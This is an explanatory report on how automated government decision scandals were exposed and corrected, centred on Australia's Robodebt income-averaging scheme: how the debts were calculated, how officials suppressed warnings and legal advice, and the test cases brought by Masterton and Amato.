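# How government algorithm scandals were corrected: Australia, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States

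## What an automated government decision is, and what counts as correcting one

Between 2013 and 2020, several governments used software to decide, wholly or largely, who owed money, who received care and what grades students got. Some of these systems were wrong or unlawful on a large scale. In August 2020, the authorities in England withdrew a statistical model for exam grades four days after students received their results. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts from averaged incomes. According to the official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it ran from a pilot in April 2015 until November 2019, when the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averages alone. In the Netherlands, the whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021 over its treatment of parents who had received childcare benefits (Government of the Netherlands, *Prime Minister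 Rutte tenders resignation of the government*, 2021).

People would ordinarily call all three events corrections, but they were quite different. In England the authorities abandoned the faulty results. In Australia the debts already raised stayed on the books until 2020, when the government reduced them to zero. The Dutch government's resignation did not by itself repay any parents. Comparing such cases requires some agreement on what an automated decision is and what counts as correcting one.

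### Three kinds of automated decision

An automated decision is an official decision that software makes, or one that an official signs but that in practice adopts the software's output. The definition includes signed decisions because a signature doesn't show how much the official did to reach the decision. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), by Australia's Attorney-General's Department, describes a range of arrangements. At one end, a computer extracts data for an official to read. Towards the other, it recommends a decision, and the official signs it without significant analysis of their own.

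Others define automated decisions differently. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, covers any computer system that automates part of the process, including data matching between agencies. The welfare law scholar Terry Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, excludes software that only aids an official. Carney thinks it "a stretch" to call even Robodebt automated decision-making, since the main change was that the department removed human investigators from an older data-matching process. Carney still includes it because, however crude the software, their removal left nobody making the decision.

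Most automation in Australia's federal government is software applying fixed rules. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a program that reads an applicant's age from identity documents and approves a payment if the applicant is over 18. Income averaging, the method behind Robodebt, was also a fixed rule. It divided a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights and treated the result as what the person earned in each. Such rules are legible, meaning that an outsider who knows the rule can recalculate the result by hand.

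A statistical model can assign an outcome that no formula in the law determines, as England's standardisation model did in 2020 when it fitted students' grades to their school's past results. Some models, called learned models, derive the rule itself from past data instead of applying one that a person wrote. The Attorney-General's Department gives the hypothetical example of a model that uses earlier applications for charitable payments to infer whether a new application has a charitable purpose. Even the programmers may be unable to explain a particular result.

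A risk score is a number that ranks people by their estimated likelihood of fraud or error, so that officials know whom to investigate. The Dutch tax authority, which also paid childcare benefits, had a model that produced such scores. According to the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used citizenship as one of its indicators. A risk score is not formally a decision, which can limit people's ability to challenge it. Australian courts, for example, generally treat something as a "decision" only if it is final and operative, which excludes the conclusions an official reaches on the way. Someone singled out by a score may therefore have nothing to challenge until a debt or a refusal arrives.

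Real systems combine these kinds with each other and with human choices. In the Dutch affair, a learned model helped select files for review, but the tax authority's reading of the law determined how much parents lost. Under its all-or-nothing rule, a parent with a small shortfall or a missing document lost the whole year's benefit. The Venice Commission found that the law permitted a milder reading, so the term "algorithm scandal" only partly describes the affair.

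### Why one faulty rule does so much damage

Software with a faulty rule makes the same mistake in every file that meets the same condition until somebody changes the rule, whereas a caseworker who misunderstands a rule gets some files wrong while a colleague may get similar ones right. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), which advises officials on drafting legislation, lists among the risks "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period".

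A rule in software can be right when it is written and become wrong when the law changes. Until April 2022, Australian law required officials to reduce or cancel the income support of job seekers who persistently missed compulsory tasks, such as appointments, without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials discretion, which meant they had to consider each person's circumstances first. The departments did not update the software, which kept cancelling payments. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 964 people lost a payment that was already below the poverty line.

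Individual errors can also be small. Carney describes another fault in Australian benefit software, which misallocated earnings when a period of work overlapped two payment fortnights. The error in any one fortnight was often small, but the sums built up over long periods, and the fault produced at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. By comparison, Robodebt produced 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people.

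Officials can repeat an error on this scale without any software. The Venice Commission compares the Dutch affair with cases in Norway and Ireland. In Norway, the welfare agency for years misapplied European law on benefits and travel abroad, and some recipients went to prison for fraud they had not committed. In Ireland, the state unlawfully charged elderly care home residents for nearly three decades. Automation adds speed and removes the employee who might have noticed something odd, though the Norwegian and Irish cases suggest that employees can't be relied on to catch such errors.

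Uniform errors should in principle be easier to undo, because a single finding against the rule applies to every file it touched, but the agency must be able to find those files. Carney reports that Robodebt cases carried no internal tag, so somebody had to search debt files by hand for suspiciously steady runs of fortnightly earnings to identify the cases that had reached the appeals tribunal.

### The reversed burden of proof

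Anyone who applies for a benefit normally has to show that they qualify. The burden of proof is reversed when the state asserts a debt or a suspicion that it has not proved, and the citizen must disprove it. Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023) write that Robodebt recipients had to "prosecute their innocence" with documents about income from years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the legal power to demand the same payslips itself. Carney counts the reversal among the reasons the scheme was unlawful, because an average is not evidence of what a person earned in a given fortnight, and so the department had no evidence of a debt even if the recipient did not respond.

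The Dutch case is less clear-cut, because parents had a legal duty to show that they had paid their share of the childcare costs. But the tax authority paid the benefit in advance, based on an estimate and with little initial checking, and its later demands could go back five years. By then, a parent who had acted in good faith might have no record of the hours used, or might depend on a childminder who had none. The authority treated missing records as a reason to reclaim the entire benefit.

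Reversing the burden of proof helps keep a faulty system running. If a person who does nothing ends up owing the money, then confusion, illness, a lost payslip or a letter sent to an old address all produce the same result as a genuine debt. The agency collects the money and receives few objections. Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 faulty Robodebt debts reached external review. Nobody knows how many people gave up at the internal review that had to come first. A low number of appeals is weak evidence that the decisions were right, and almost no evidence when people have to disprove their debts.

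### Five steps of correction

Correction covers five steps, which can happen years apart: stopping the system, admitting the error, repaying people, holding someone responsible, and changing the rules. Australia stopped raising debts from averages alone in 2019 and cancelled the existing ones in 2020, but a court did not approve the latest compensation settlement, of A$475 million, until 23 June 2026. That same year, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared four others, according to the news site BTW Media. The government was still assigning the work of changing the rules in July 2026. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the attorney-general had the task of developing a framework for federal agencies.

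The order varies too. The Dutch parliament added a broader hardship clause to the benefits law in mid-2020, about half a year before the prime minister apologised on the government's behalf.

Any step can also be incomplete. After the head of Australia's employment department ordered a pause in the unlawful cancellations described above, the system cancelled payments to another 45 job seekers under a neighbouring provision that the department had not yet paused. In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman recommended compensation for parents whose benefits the tax authority had wrongly stopped, but the authority did not offer it, and parents had to apply for damages themselves.

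Much of the disagreement over whether a country's safeguards worked comes from which steps people count and how long a delay they accept. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) called the Dutch failings serious and systemic but concluded that "eventually the rule of law mechanisms did work". Carney sees an almost total breakdown of checks and balances in Robodebt, even though a court challenge also ended that scheme.

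### The channels and what each can compel

A correction channel is a route by which outsiders can force a correction. Courts have the strongest powers. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted within the law and can annul a decision that did not. But somebody has to bring the case, and the judges have to recognise the problem. Some Dutch parents won at first instance, but the tax authority appealed to the country's highest administrative court, which upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 23 October 2019. Legality is also a narrow test. Carney imagines a scheme with all of Robodebt's faults except its illegality, and doubts that anything short of a change of government would have ended it under the law of the time. Appeals tribunals are easier to reach, and in Australia they can remake a decision on its merits and are free for welfare recipients. However, a ruling on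 one person's file does not by itself stop the system.

An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints against government. The office can usually only recommend remedies, so "change requires political will", as the Venice Commission observes. In the Australian investigation of the cancelled payments, for example, the ombudsman concluded that two agencies had acted contrary to law and recommended that they fix it. Ombudsmen can also have difficulty getting the facts, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed requiring departments by law to use their best endeavours to assist the ombudsman. Other watchdogs also investigate government decisions. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, reported in July 2020 that the tax authority's risk model had relied on discriminatory data about citizenship.

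Journalists can publish but have no power to compel anyone. They depend on leaks, willing sources and freedom-of-information requests. In Australia, cabinet documents are exempt from such requests; the royal commission recommended repealing the exemption, but the government refused. Publication mostly works by prompting others to act. In the Dutch case, the efforts of the parents' lawyers led to press coverage and to further questions from the ombudsman and individual members of parliament. A government advisory committee then proposed a compensation scheme.

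A legislature can question ministers and change the law. Under the Dutch constitution, a single member can demand information, and ministers have three weeks to answer, or six if they can justify the delay. But no court will enforce that right. A parliamentary inquiry found that the cabinet had misinformed parliament several times. Thirty of the 150 members of the lower house can force a debate, but committee hearings need a majority, which the governing parties tend to control.

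An inquiry can take evidence under oath. The most powerful form in Australia is the royal commission, which is set up by the government and can compel witnesses and documents. The Robodebt royal commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). No journalist or ombudsman could have gathered as much evidence. But the government created the commission only in August 2022, nearly three years after averaging had ended, so it could explain the failure but not stop it, and its 57 recommendations were not binding.

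Protesters and voters have no formal power over a particular decision. Protesters can make a policy hard to defend, although Australian ministers deflected the online campaign #NotMyDebt for years. Voters can remove a government, but only at fixed or infrequent dates, and they have many other issues to consider.

### The choice of cases

In each of the following cases from Australia, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, public bodies relied on automated decisions about money, care or education, or on risk scores that fed into them. Court rulings, official inquiries or journalists' reconstructions establish at least roughly how each system worked and who challenged it. The cases are all failures that came to light, so they cannot show how often automated decisions go wrong.

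## Robodebt: how the debts were calculated and why early warnings failed

Australia pays income support by the fortnight but taxes income by the year. Robodebt used annual tax figures to recalculate fortnightly payments that the government had made up to five years earlier.

By law, a recipient's entitlement for a fortnight depends on their income in that fortnight. Recipients declared their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments agency Centrelink, while employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office as an annual total. If the tax office's figure was higher than the declared earnings, the recipient might have under-declared and been overpaid, or might have earned the extra money in months when they received no benefit and owed nothing.

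Officials had compared such records for more than 30 years, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). A mismatch used to start an investigation. An experienced officer examined the file, talked to the recipient and, if necessary, got details from the employer. Officers used income averaging only when they could not find the fortnightly figures, and usually with the recipient's agreement. The royal commission accepted that averaging was legitimate if other evidence showed that the person's income had been regular.

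Robodebt made this last resort the default. According to the commission's description in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a computer system compared the tax data with the declarations and, where they differed, the department told the recipient to go online and explain. If the recipient did not respond, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the system averaged that total over the fortnights under review. Someone who truthfully confirmed a year's earnings could therefore be given a false debt. The system could also add a 10% penalty. To collect the money, the department docked current benefits, hired debt collectors or seized tax refunds.

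### A worked example

Suppose, using round figures rather than actual benefit rates, that a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then stops working and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13. Recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit (the free area), and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents (the taper). The student earns nothing while on the benefit, so is entitled to the full A$500 each fortnight and owes no debt.

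The tax office's record contains only the total, A$26,000. Dividing it by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income, the benefit would fall by half of A$900, which is A$450, and the student would be entitled to only A$50. The system therefore finds an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 benefit fortnights:

13 × A$450 = A$5,850

With the 10% penalty, the bill comes to A$6,435.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
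|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | no claim made | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Averaging shifts A$13,000 of earnings from fortnights in which the student claimed nothing to fortnights in which the student needed support. On the averaged figures, the student would also have qualified for A$50 a fortnight in the first half of the year, but had made no claim then, so nothing in that half offsets the shift.

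The error can also favour the recipient. Someone on benefits all year who earns A$200 every second fortnight, and nothing in between, should have their benefit reduced by A$50 in each working fortnight, or A$650 over the year. Averaging spreads the earnings to A$100 a fortnight, which is within the free area, so no reduction is calculated.

The system often averaged income over the period of employment that the employer had reported. If the employer in the first example had recorded that the job ended halfway through the year, the system would have divided A$26,000 by 13 fortnights, got the correct A$2,000 and found no debt. But the reported period did not always match the period worked. Averaging also works for people who earn a steady wage all year, so its errors fell mainly on those with irregular work. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the royal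 commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

### From a backlog to a budget measure

The idea came from Human Services' compliance branch in 2014. That November, an official wrote that matching had produced 260,000 discrepancies for the latest tax year and that staff could review only about 30,000 of them. The department also had 866,857 unexamined discrepancies from the three previous tax years. Automatic averaging would let it pursue them all, and officials soon estimated gross savings of A$1.2 billion. The royal commission thought they had misjudged the backlog, because staff had already reviewed about 20,000 files for each of those years and had probably found most of the real overpayments.

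Human Services tested the method before proposing it. In the 2014 test, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the figure calculated manually, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), a guide for officials that recommends checking it against the full report. The department therefore had good reason to know that averaging rarely produced the right amount. The percentage covers differences of any size and in either direction, so it does not show how inflated the debts were. In a planning memo that December, officials recorded that averaging had increased debts by 13.06%. This overall figure can conceal much larger errors in individual cases, because debts that are too low partly cancel out those that are too high.

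The managers behind the idea were not lawyers and believed that the law permitted it. In a June 2014 minute, they cited a section of the Social Security Act that allows averaging only in specific circumstances. They thought the main obstacle was their own department's policy of averaging only as a last resort.

The Department of Social Services, a separate body, was responsible for the legislation. Its officials heard about the plan in October 2014. Two of them later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they had found it laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear, but they did not tell Human Services. On 7 November a Social Services policy official told colleagues that the method did not comply with the legislation, and could not see how anyone would defend the resulting decisions in a tribunal or court. The formal legal advice, which a department lawyer gave in a single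 sentence on 18 December, was milder. It said that a debt based on smoothed income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody passed this on to Human Services before Christmas.

Scott Morrison became social services minister five days after the advice. On 30 December he met Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, and asked for a brief on protecting the integrity of welfare spending. Officials included the averaging plan in drafts of the brief. On 16 January 2015 Andrew Whitecross, a senior Social Services official, warned deputy secretary Serena Wilson much more plainly than the lawyer had that debts calculated this way would have no legal basis.

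Social Services sent its objections to Human Services on 20 January. Three days later, Social Services received a new draft in which Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had removed every reference to "smoothing", "averaging", "apportioning" and legislative change. Social Services objected again, and the brief that Morrison signed on 20 February did include the need for new legislation. According to *Justice for Robodebt*, it also acknowledged that the tax data could not be relied on to give accurate fortnightly incomes. But the final wording made it hard to recognise averaging, or to see that averaging was why the law had to change.

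The proposal went to cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee on 25 March 2015, as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. By then the paper no longer mentioned averaging or the need for legislation. Ministers read instead that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". In a December draft of a due diligence checklist, officials had answered "no" when asked whether the plan required legislation, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that they had consulted a department lawyer about it.

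The royal commission concluded that Withnell had deliberately set out to mislead cabinet. It also found that Campbell had known the paper was misleading but stayed silent because Morrison wanted the plan and the savings were impossible without averaging. Campbell called the failure to correct the paper an oversight. Morrison testified that he had been told averaging was an established practice, but the commission rejected his testimony as untrue. In the commission's view, he had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why a plan that needed new legislation in February no longer needed it in March. The anti-corruption body later found that Withnell had corruptly misled Social Services, but it cleared Campbell and Morrison of corrupt conduct.

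Social Services could still have intervened, since it received the draft cabinet paper three weeks before the meeting. Wilson testified that she had not known Human Services would go ahead with averaging. The commission accepted this but found that she had avoided asking too closely because Human Services resisted her department's advice and the minister wanted the proposal to proceed. On 23 January a Human Services manager offered Withnell a legal argument, quoting the same section of the Social Security Act that was misread in the June 2014 minute. The commission called the argument misconceived. Officials responded to the 2014 advice by removing from the cabinet paper the words that had prompted it.

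### What the pilot showed

Human Services ran a pilot in two phases, covering 1,000 recipients and then another 1,600. About 60% did not respond, far more than the budget estimates had assumed. Since the department averaged the income of people who did not respond, the pilot implied that about 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably wrong. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Campbell, but according to a November 2015 email, Withnell said it would not go to her. The royal commission could not establish why. Campbell might have heard the results orally and preferred not to have them in writing, or officials might have been afraid to give her bad news.

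Staff started doing the reviews manually on 1 July 2015, and the online system went live on 11 July 2016. The government extended the scheme twice, eventually to cover income from 2017–18. Over the three financial years from 2017–18, the share of debts calculated with averaging ranged from about 52% to 66%, in line with the pilot's results.

### Colleen Taylor and the front-line staff

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, noticed in 2015 that the new process did not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. In early 2016 Taylor raised the problem with a supervisor and an internal help desk, and then with more senior managers. None of this reached the minister, whose briefings during 2016 covered record numbers of reviews and the savings from them but left out the staff's concerns.

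In January 2017, as public criticism grew, Campbell told all staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. The Northern Daily Leader reports that Taylor replied that Centrelink was in effect stealing from its customers and that Campbell had been misled about the scheme. The royal commission found that Campbell did not engage with these concerns. The Canberra Times reports that other public servants also told the commission that nobody had taken their warnings seriously.

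Another Centrelink worker went to a journalist. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, learned of this on 10 January 2017 and within 15 minutes had dictated a response that did not address the allegation that debts were wrong. The whistleblower had identified five faults in the system. In some, the software misidentified the employer and so counted the same income twice. Staff also had orders limiting their ability to correct errors, and they could not check the system's results against evidence a recipient had already supplied. The department publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect while it was introducing a manual check.

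Taylor and the whistleblower knew from their daily work what the 2014 test had shown in aggregate. But staff could report problems only to managers who were judged on completed reviews and savings, and skipping the checks increased both.

### The media counter-attack

By early 2017 thousands of people had received letters and many were complaining publicly. Much of the argument was about a supposed 20% error rate. The department had revealed that about 80% of the initial letters sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics treated the other 20%, where the review had found no debt, as mistakes. The department denied this, saying the letters only asked for information. The dispute missed the larger problem, which was that the false debts were among the 80%.

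The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, did raise the larger problem when its head, Cassandra Goldie, wrote to Tudge about averaging and about recipients having to disprove their debts. Tudge acted on her complaints about how the system worked in practice, and from February the department required a manual step before it calculated a debt by averaging. It also suspended averaging in many unfinished reviews until August and renamed the programme. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the royal commission accepted that Tudge partly wanted to improve the system, but found that he also wanted to avoid scrutiny of its basic features, which he did not change.

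Meanwhile, the department's media staff answered critics with standard lines that nobody had checked for accuracy. One stated aim was to get the criticism "shut down as quickly as possible". The government also released personal information about recipients who had complained. The commission found that Tudge had used such information to distract from the scheme's problems and discourage people from talking about them, and called this an abuse of ministerial power. Many of the people affected depended on the department for their income, and seeing a complainant's details in the news gave others a good reason not to talk to journalists.

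The government did not change course after people with alleged debts died by suicide. By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two such deaths and knew that the families considered the scheme a factor. The department examined whether staff had followed procedure in one of the cases, but the commission considered this examination superficial. Tudge did not order a review of the whole scheme.

### Tribunal rulings that nobody published

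On 8 March 2017 the welfare law scholar Terry Carney, then a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled for a recipient who had challenged a debt. He found that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law, and ordered Human Services to recalculate the amount from fortnightly salary records. Tribunal members had made similar rulings in other cases in 2016 and 2017.

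A lawyer at Human Services reviewed the ruling and found no legal error or grounds for an appeal. A senior manager later accepted before the royal commission that not appealing amounted to admitting the decision was right. Yet the department applied such rulings only to the person who had brought the case, and continued to average everyone else's income. It thought it could do this because not all the other tribunal members had adopted the same reasoning.

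This worked because the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions on social security, so recipients preparing a case could not learn that others had won with the same argument. Tribunal members generally did not know that the department had lost on this point and chosen not to appeal. Had they known, they would have seen how little confidence the department's lawyers had in averaging. The commission found that the department had breached its duty to inform the tribunal of these rulings.

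If Human Services accepted a ruling against it, it lost only that debt, whereas an appeal risked a public ruling against the whole scheme. A department lawyer said much the same about a decision of 4 May 2018, warning that an appeal would bring the question of illegality into the open. Social Services discontinued its appeal in that case. One explanation given to the commission was that officials wanted to spare recipients the strain of further litigation. The commission was sceptical, and noted that this concern could not in any case have outweighed the legality of a government programme.

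The legal argument became public anyway. On 20 July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks presented a paper on Robodebt's legal flaws at an administrative law conference. A Human Services lawyer in the audience sent updates to the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, who emailed Campbell a summary that evening. Neither took the matter further. In April 2018 Carney published an article making the same argument. By then Renée Leon had replaced Campbell at Human Services, and she asked Musolino more than once whether the scheme was lawful. Musolino assured her that it was, arguing that officials could rely on the best evidence available. The commission rejected this reasoning because the best available evidence may still be too weak to prove a debt. It found that Musolino had no reasonable basis for the assurance, although the anti-corruption body later cleared her of corrupt conduct.

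### The Ombudsman's first investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in January 2017. The office could compel departments to hand over documents and answer questions, and it told Social Services that it would examine whether the scheme was lawful.

At that point Human Services had never obtained legal advice on averaging as Robodebt used it. Barry Jackson, who was running the department while Campbell was on leave, had asked for some on 6 January. The royal commission found that Campbell stopped the work because she feared the Ombudsman might discover that the scheme was unlawful. Social Services did have legal advice, the sentence from December 2014, but Wilson and two colleagues did not mention it when they met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January.

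Social Services then asked a lawyer who had worked on the first opinion for a second one. The lawyer now advised that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The commission found that this advice was wrong, that the lawyer most likely knew it was wrong, and that a manager's pressure had influenced it.

On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for its legal advice on averaging. An official asked the lawyer to explain why the two pieces of advice "appear different but don't contradict each other", then prepared a reply with both attached. The commission found that Wilson decided to withhold the 2014 advice. But Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman the brief that Morrison signed in February 2015, which referred to new legislation. When the Ombudsman's office asked about this on 24 February, Social Services sent both pieces of advice and falsely said that Human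 Services had adjusted the process after the 2014 objections. The anti-corruption body later found that Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading the Ombudsman.

The appendix to the Ombudsman's April 2017 report included a letter from Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, stating that the scheme was operating lawfully. Pratt did not know about the 2014 advice and had not checked whether any existed. The Ombudsman gave Pratt's assurance considerable weight and did not independently examine whether the scheme was lawful.

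The deception was serious, but the Ombudsman's staff had seen documents that contradicted each other. They could have used their compulsory powers to demand an explanation, obtained their own legal advice or referred the question to the tribunal. Officials at Human Services believed they were negotiating the report's contents, and the commission found no evidence that anyone at the Ombudsman's office had corrected them.

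The investigation therefore ended up protecting the scheme. Tudge used the report to deflect criticism, and when Michael Keenan became minister that December, officials told him that the Ombudsman had endorsed the system's ability to calculate debts accurately. The report was still being misread in 2026, when the National Anti-Corruption Commission wrote that the Ombudsman had determined that the scheme complied with legislation. The royal commission had criticised the Ombudsman for failing to examine that question.

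Other watchdogs did less. The federal office that coordinates government legal services asked Human Services in early 2017 whether the scheme raised a significant legal issue, and dropped the matter after a conversation with Musolino that nobody recorded. The privacy regulator made three narrow assessments of how agencies handled the data, under a procedure that gave it no power to demand documents.

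### The PwC report and the Clayton Utz draft

Human Services also brought in outside experts. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, the government's Digital Transformation Agency had four days to do a review that should have taken four weeks, and it warned against presenting its involvement as an endorsement. Data61, part of the national science agency, studied the accuracy of the tax data, but an inadvertent error in the data it received limited the value of its report.

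The consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) spent far longer on the scheme, from February to June 2017. Its staff nearly finished a report criticising how the scheme worked, but PwC never delivered it, even though the department paid the full fee. The royal commission inferred that Campbell had decided against receiving the report because its contents would damage the department's reputation and her own. The commission relied on circumstantial evidence, since nobody wrote the decision down. When the National Anti-Corruption Commission asked PwC in 2025 for records of an instruction not to complete the report, the firm produced eight documents, none of which mentioned such an instruction.

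A year later, Social Services obtained external legal advice but did nothing with it. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director there, had doubted the legality of averaging since early 2017, and Carney's article strengthened her doubts. Managers declined her first request for outside advice, but another manager, Allyson Essex, approved a later one in July 2018. The law firm Clayton Utz sent a draft on 14 August. Its conclusions were a particular problem for Campbell, who had run Human Services while it built Robodebt and had since become head of Social Services.

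Essex agreed in September that staff should prepare a submission to the minister about the draft. Lumley kept pressing the issue, compiled a folder with all the legal advice on the scheme, and raised the matter again in December. No submission went to the minister. Essex testified to telling two senior colleagues about the draft, but both denied it and the commission believed them. Social Services paid the firm's invoice without asking for a final version.

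The legal advice could be suppressed without an order because the officials who requested such advice normally decided what to do with it. A draft could therefore stay a draft indefinitely, and senior officials could truthfully say that they had not seen it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that departments either finalise such drafts within three months or record why they had not.

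### The Ombudsman's second report

In October 2018 the Ombudsman began checking whether Human Services had carried out the 2017 recommendations. This time the draft report had a section on legality. The Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, sent it to Leon in February 2019, shortly after a recipient had challenged a debt in the Federal Court. Leon met him and then wrote on 8 March that the legal position was "not uncertain", and that comments on the question could prejudice the court case. Five days later Manthorpe agreed to remove the section.

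The royal commission found that Leon had no proper basis for this statement of 8 March and that her aim was to avoid public and political scrutiny. On 27 March she received draft advice from the government's solicitors that the recipient had good prospects of winning on the issue of averaging. Two days later Manthorpe sent her an advance copy of the final report, without the section on legality, and she did not tell him that the lawyers disagreed with what she had written.

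## Robodebt: how it was exposed, stopped and compensated

Madeleine Masterton, a nurse whose alleged debt dated from her student years, brought the court case that Leon gave as a reason for silence. It was the first of two test cases that ended income averaging within ten months. By then, recipients had been complaining publicly for almost three years.

### How the scheme became public

In early December 2016 the government was still promoting Robodebt. In *Justice for Robodebt*, Justin Greggery, the senior barrister assisting the royal commission, describes how Tudge's media adviser worked with Human Services and *The Australian* on an article praising the scheme. Tudge then endorsed the scheme on television. Complaints soon appeared in the media. Masterton's lawyers, Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020), write in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* that the online system had raised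 the number of possible debts the department could pursue from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week.

Recipients compared their letters on social media, and volunteers ran a website, Not My Debt, that collected their accounts. Guardian Australia reported on the debts from December 2016. Each recipient knew only their own case, and the department could dismiss any single complaint as a misunderstanding. Many similar accounts were harder to dismiss, and averaging was simple enough for people to recognise in their own figures.

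Calls to Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, rose by 300%, and visits to its web pages on Centrelink by more than 500%. Because so many clients reported the same problem, the service asked the barrister Peter Hanks whether the method was lawful. The conference paper that Human Services' lawyers heard in July 2017 was adapted from that advice. Nobody put its legal argument to a court for another 19 months.

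Journalists and campaigners had little access to the government's own documents. Greggery found that both departments had wrongly marked papers as cabinet documents and then used the marking to refuse freedom-of-information requests. The publicity worried the government. The prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, messaged Tudge about it on WhatsApp, and Tudge returned from leave to a department preoccupied with the criticism. But the changes that followed left averaging in place.

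### What the Senate learned and what ministers withheld

The government did not control the Senate, which referred Robodebt to its Community Affairs References Committee on 8 February 2017. Human Services told the committee in writing that it had not changed how it matched data or assessed income. Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary, said much the same at a hearing on 8 March, with Campbell sitting beside her. That same day, Carney ruled in the tribunal that averages could not prove a debt. According to Greggery, Campbell told the royal commission that the department's written claim to the committee had been known to be untrue.

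In June 2017 the committee found a serious lack of procedural fairness, questioned the scheme's legality and recommended putting it on hold, according to the timeline in Victoria Legal Aid's *Learning from the failures of Robodebt*. The recommendation was not binding, and the government ignored it.

A second inquiry began in July 2019 and obtained figures from the department, by then called Services Australia. Browne and Brumby-Rendell use them to show that 79% of the people affected had been on unemployment, youth or student payments, which tend to go to people with irregular work. The department had added the penalty to about 72% of debts in the scheme's first version. Only 1.1% of debts had received a formal internal review.

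Ministers refused to hand over the legal advice. *Question without notice*, a speech by Labor member of parliament Alison Byrnes, gives the example of the draft advice of 27 March 2019 on the prospects of the Masterton case. The Senate inquiries could not get this advice, and it came to light only through the royal commission. Senators could say that the scheme looked unlawful, but without the advice they could not show that the government's own lawyers agreed.

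The royal commission could not use officials' 2017 Senate testimony to show that they had misled senators, although anyone could watch it online. Australian law bars courts and commissions from using parliamentary proceedings to question a person's truthfulness or motives. Greggery thinks the restriction made little difference to the findings, because internal documents established the same facts.

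### Masterton's disappearing debt

In June 2018 Centrelink claimed A$3,725.04 from Masterton and added a 10% penalty. On 4 February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid applied to the Federal Court for judicial review on her behalf, seeking a ruling that the demand and the penalty were unlawful. Within a week Centrelink cut the debt to A$602.87. At the first procedural hearing the government asked for time to recalculate again. In the recalculation it dropped averaging, accepted the income Masterton had originally declared and found that she owed nothing. It then argued that, without a debt, the court had nothing to decide.

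As in the tribunal, the government was giving up one debt to protect the scheme. Courts generally decide only live disputes, so an agency that can cancel any debt can end any case about one. The recipient usually had good reason to accept, since the debt was gone and continuing meant more months in court against the state. Many people had challenged their debts in the tribunal, but none of those cases had reached the Federal Court.

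In June 2019, Victoria Legal Aid filed a second case, for Deanna Amato. Masterton's case was put on hold until Amato's was resolved, so the court never ruled on the government's argument.

### Amato and the government's concession

Amato had worked full-time until February, then switched to casual work and began studying. She received a student payment for six fortnights between April and June. Averaging her annual pay overstated her income in those fortnights almost fourfold and produced a debt of A$3,215.38. Centrelink wrote to an address she had left nearly three years earlier and added a penalty for not responding. She learned of the debt when the government took her tax refund of about A$1,700.

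After Amato sued, Centrelink used its legal powers to get her payslips from her employers, as it could have done at the start. The payslips showed that it had overpaid her by A$1.48, which it waived. Documents released later showed that it had underpaid her by just over A$480.

Amato's case probably survived because the government had seized her tax refund. It had held her money for months, and whether it owed her interest depended on whether the debt had been lawful. Greggery says instead that the case survived because the facts did not allow Centrelink to recalculate the debt to zero, but Amato's own lawyers say that the debt fell to almost nothing and that the money was refunded.

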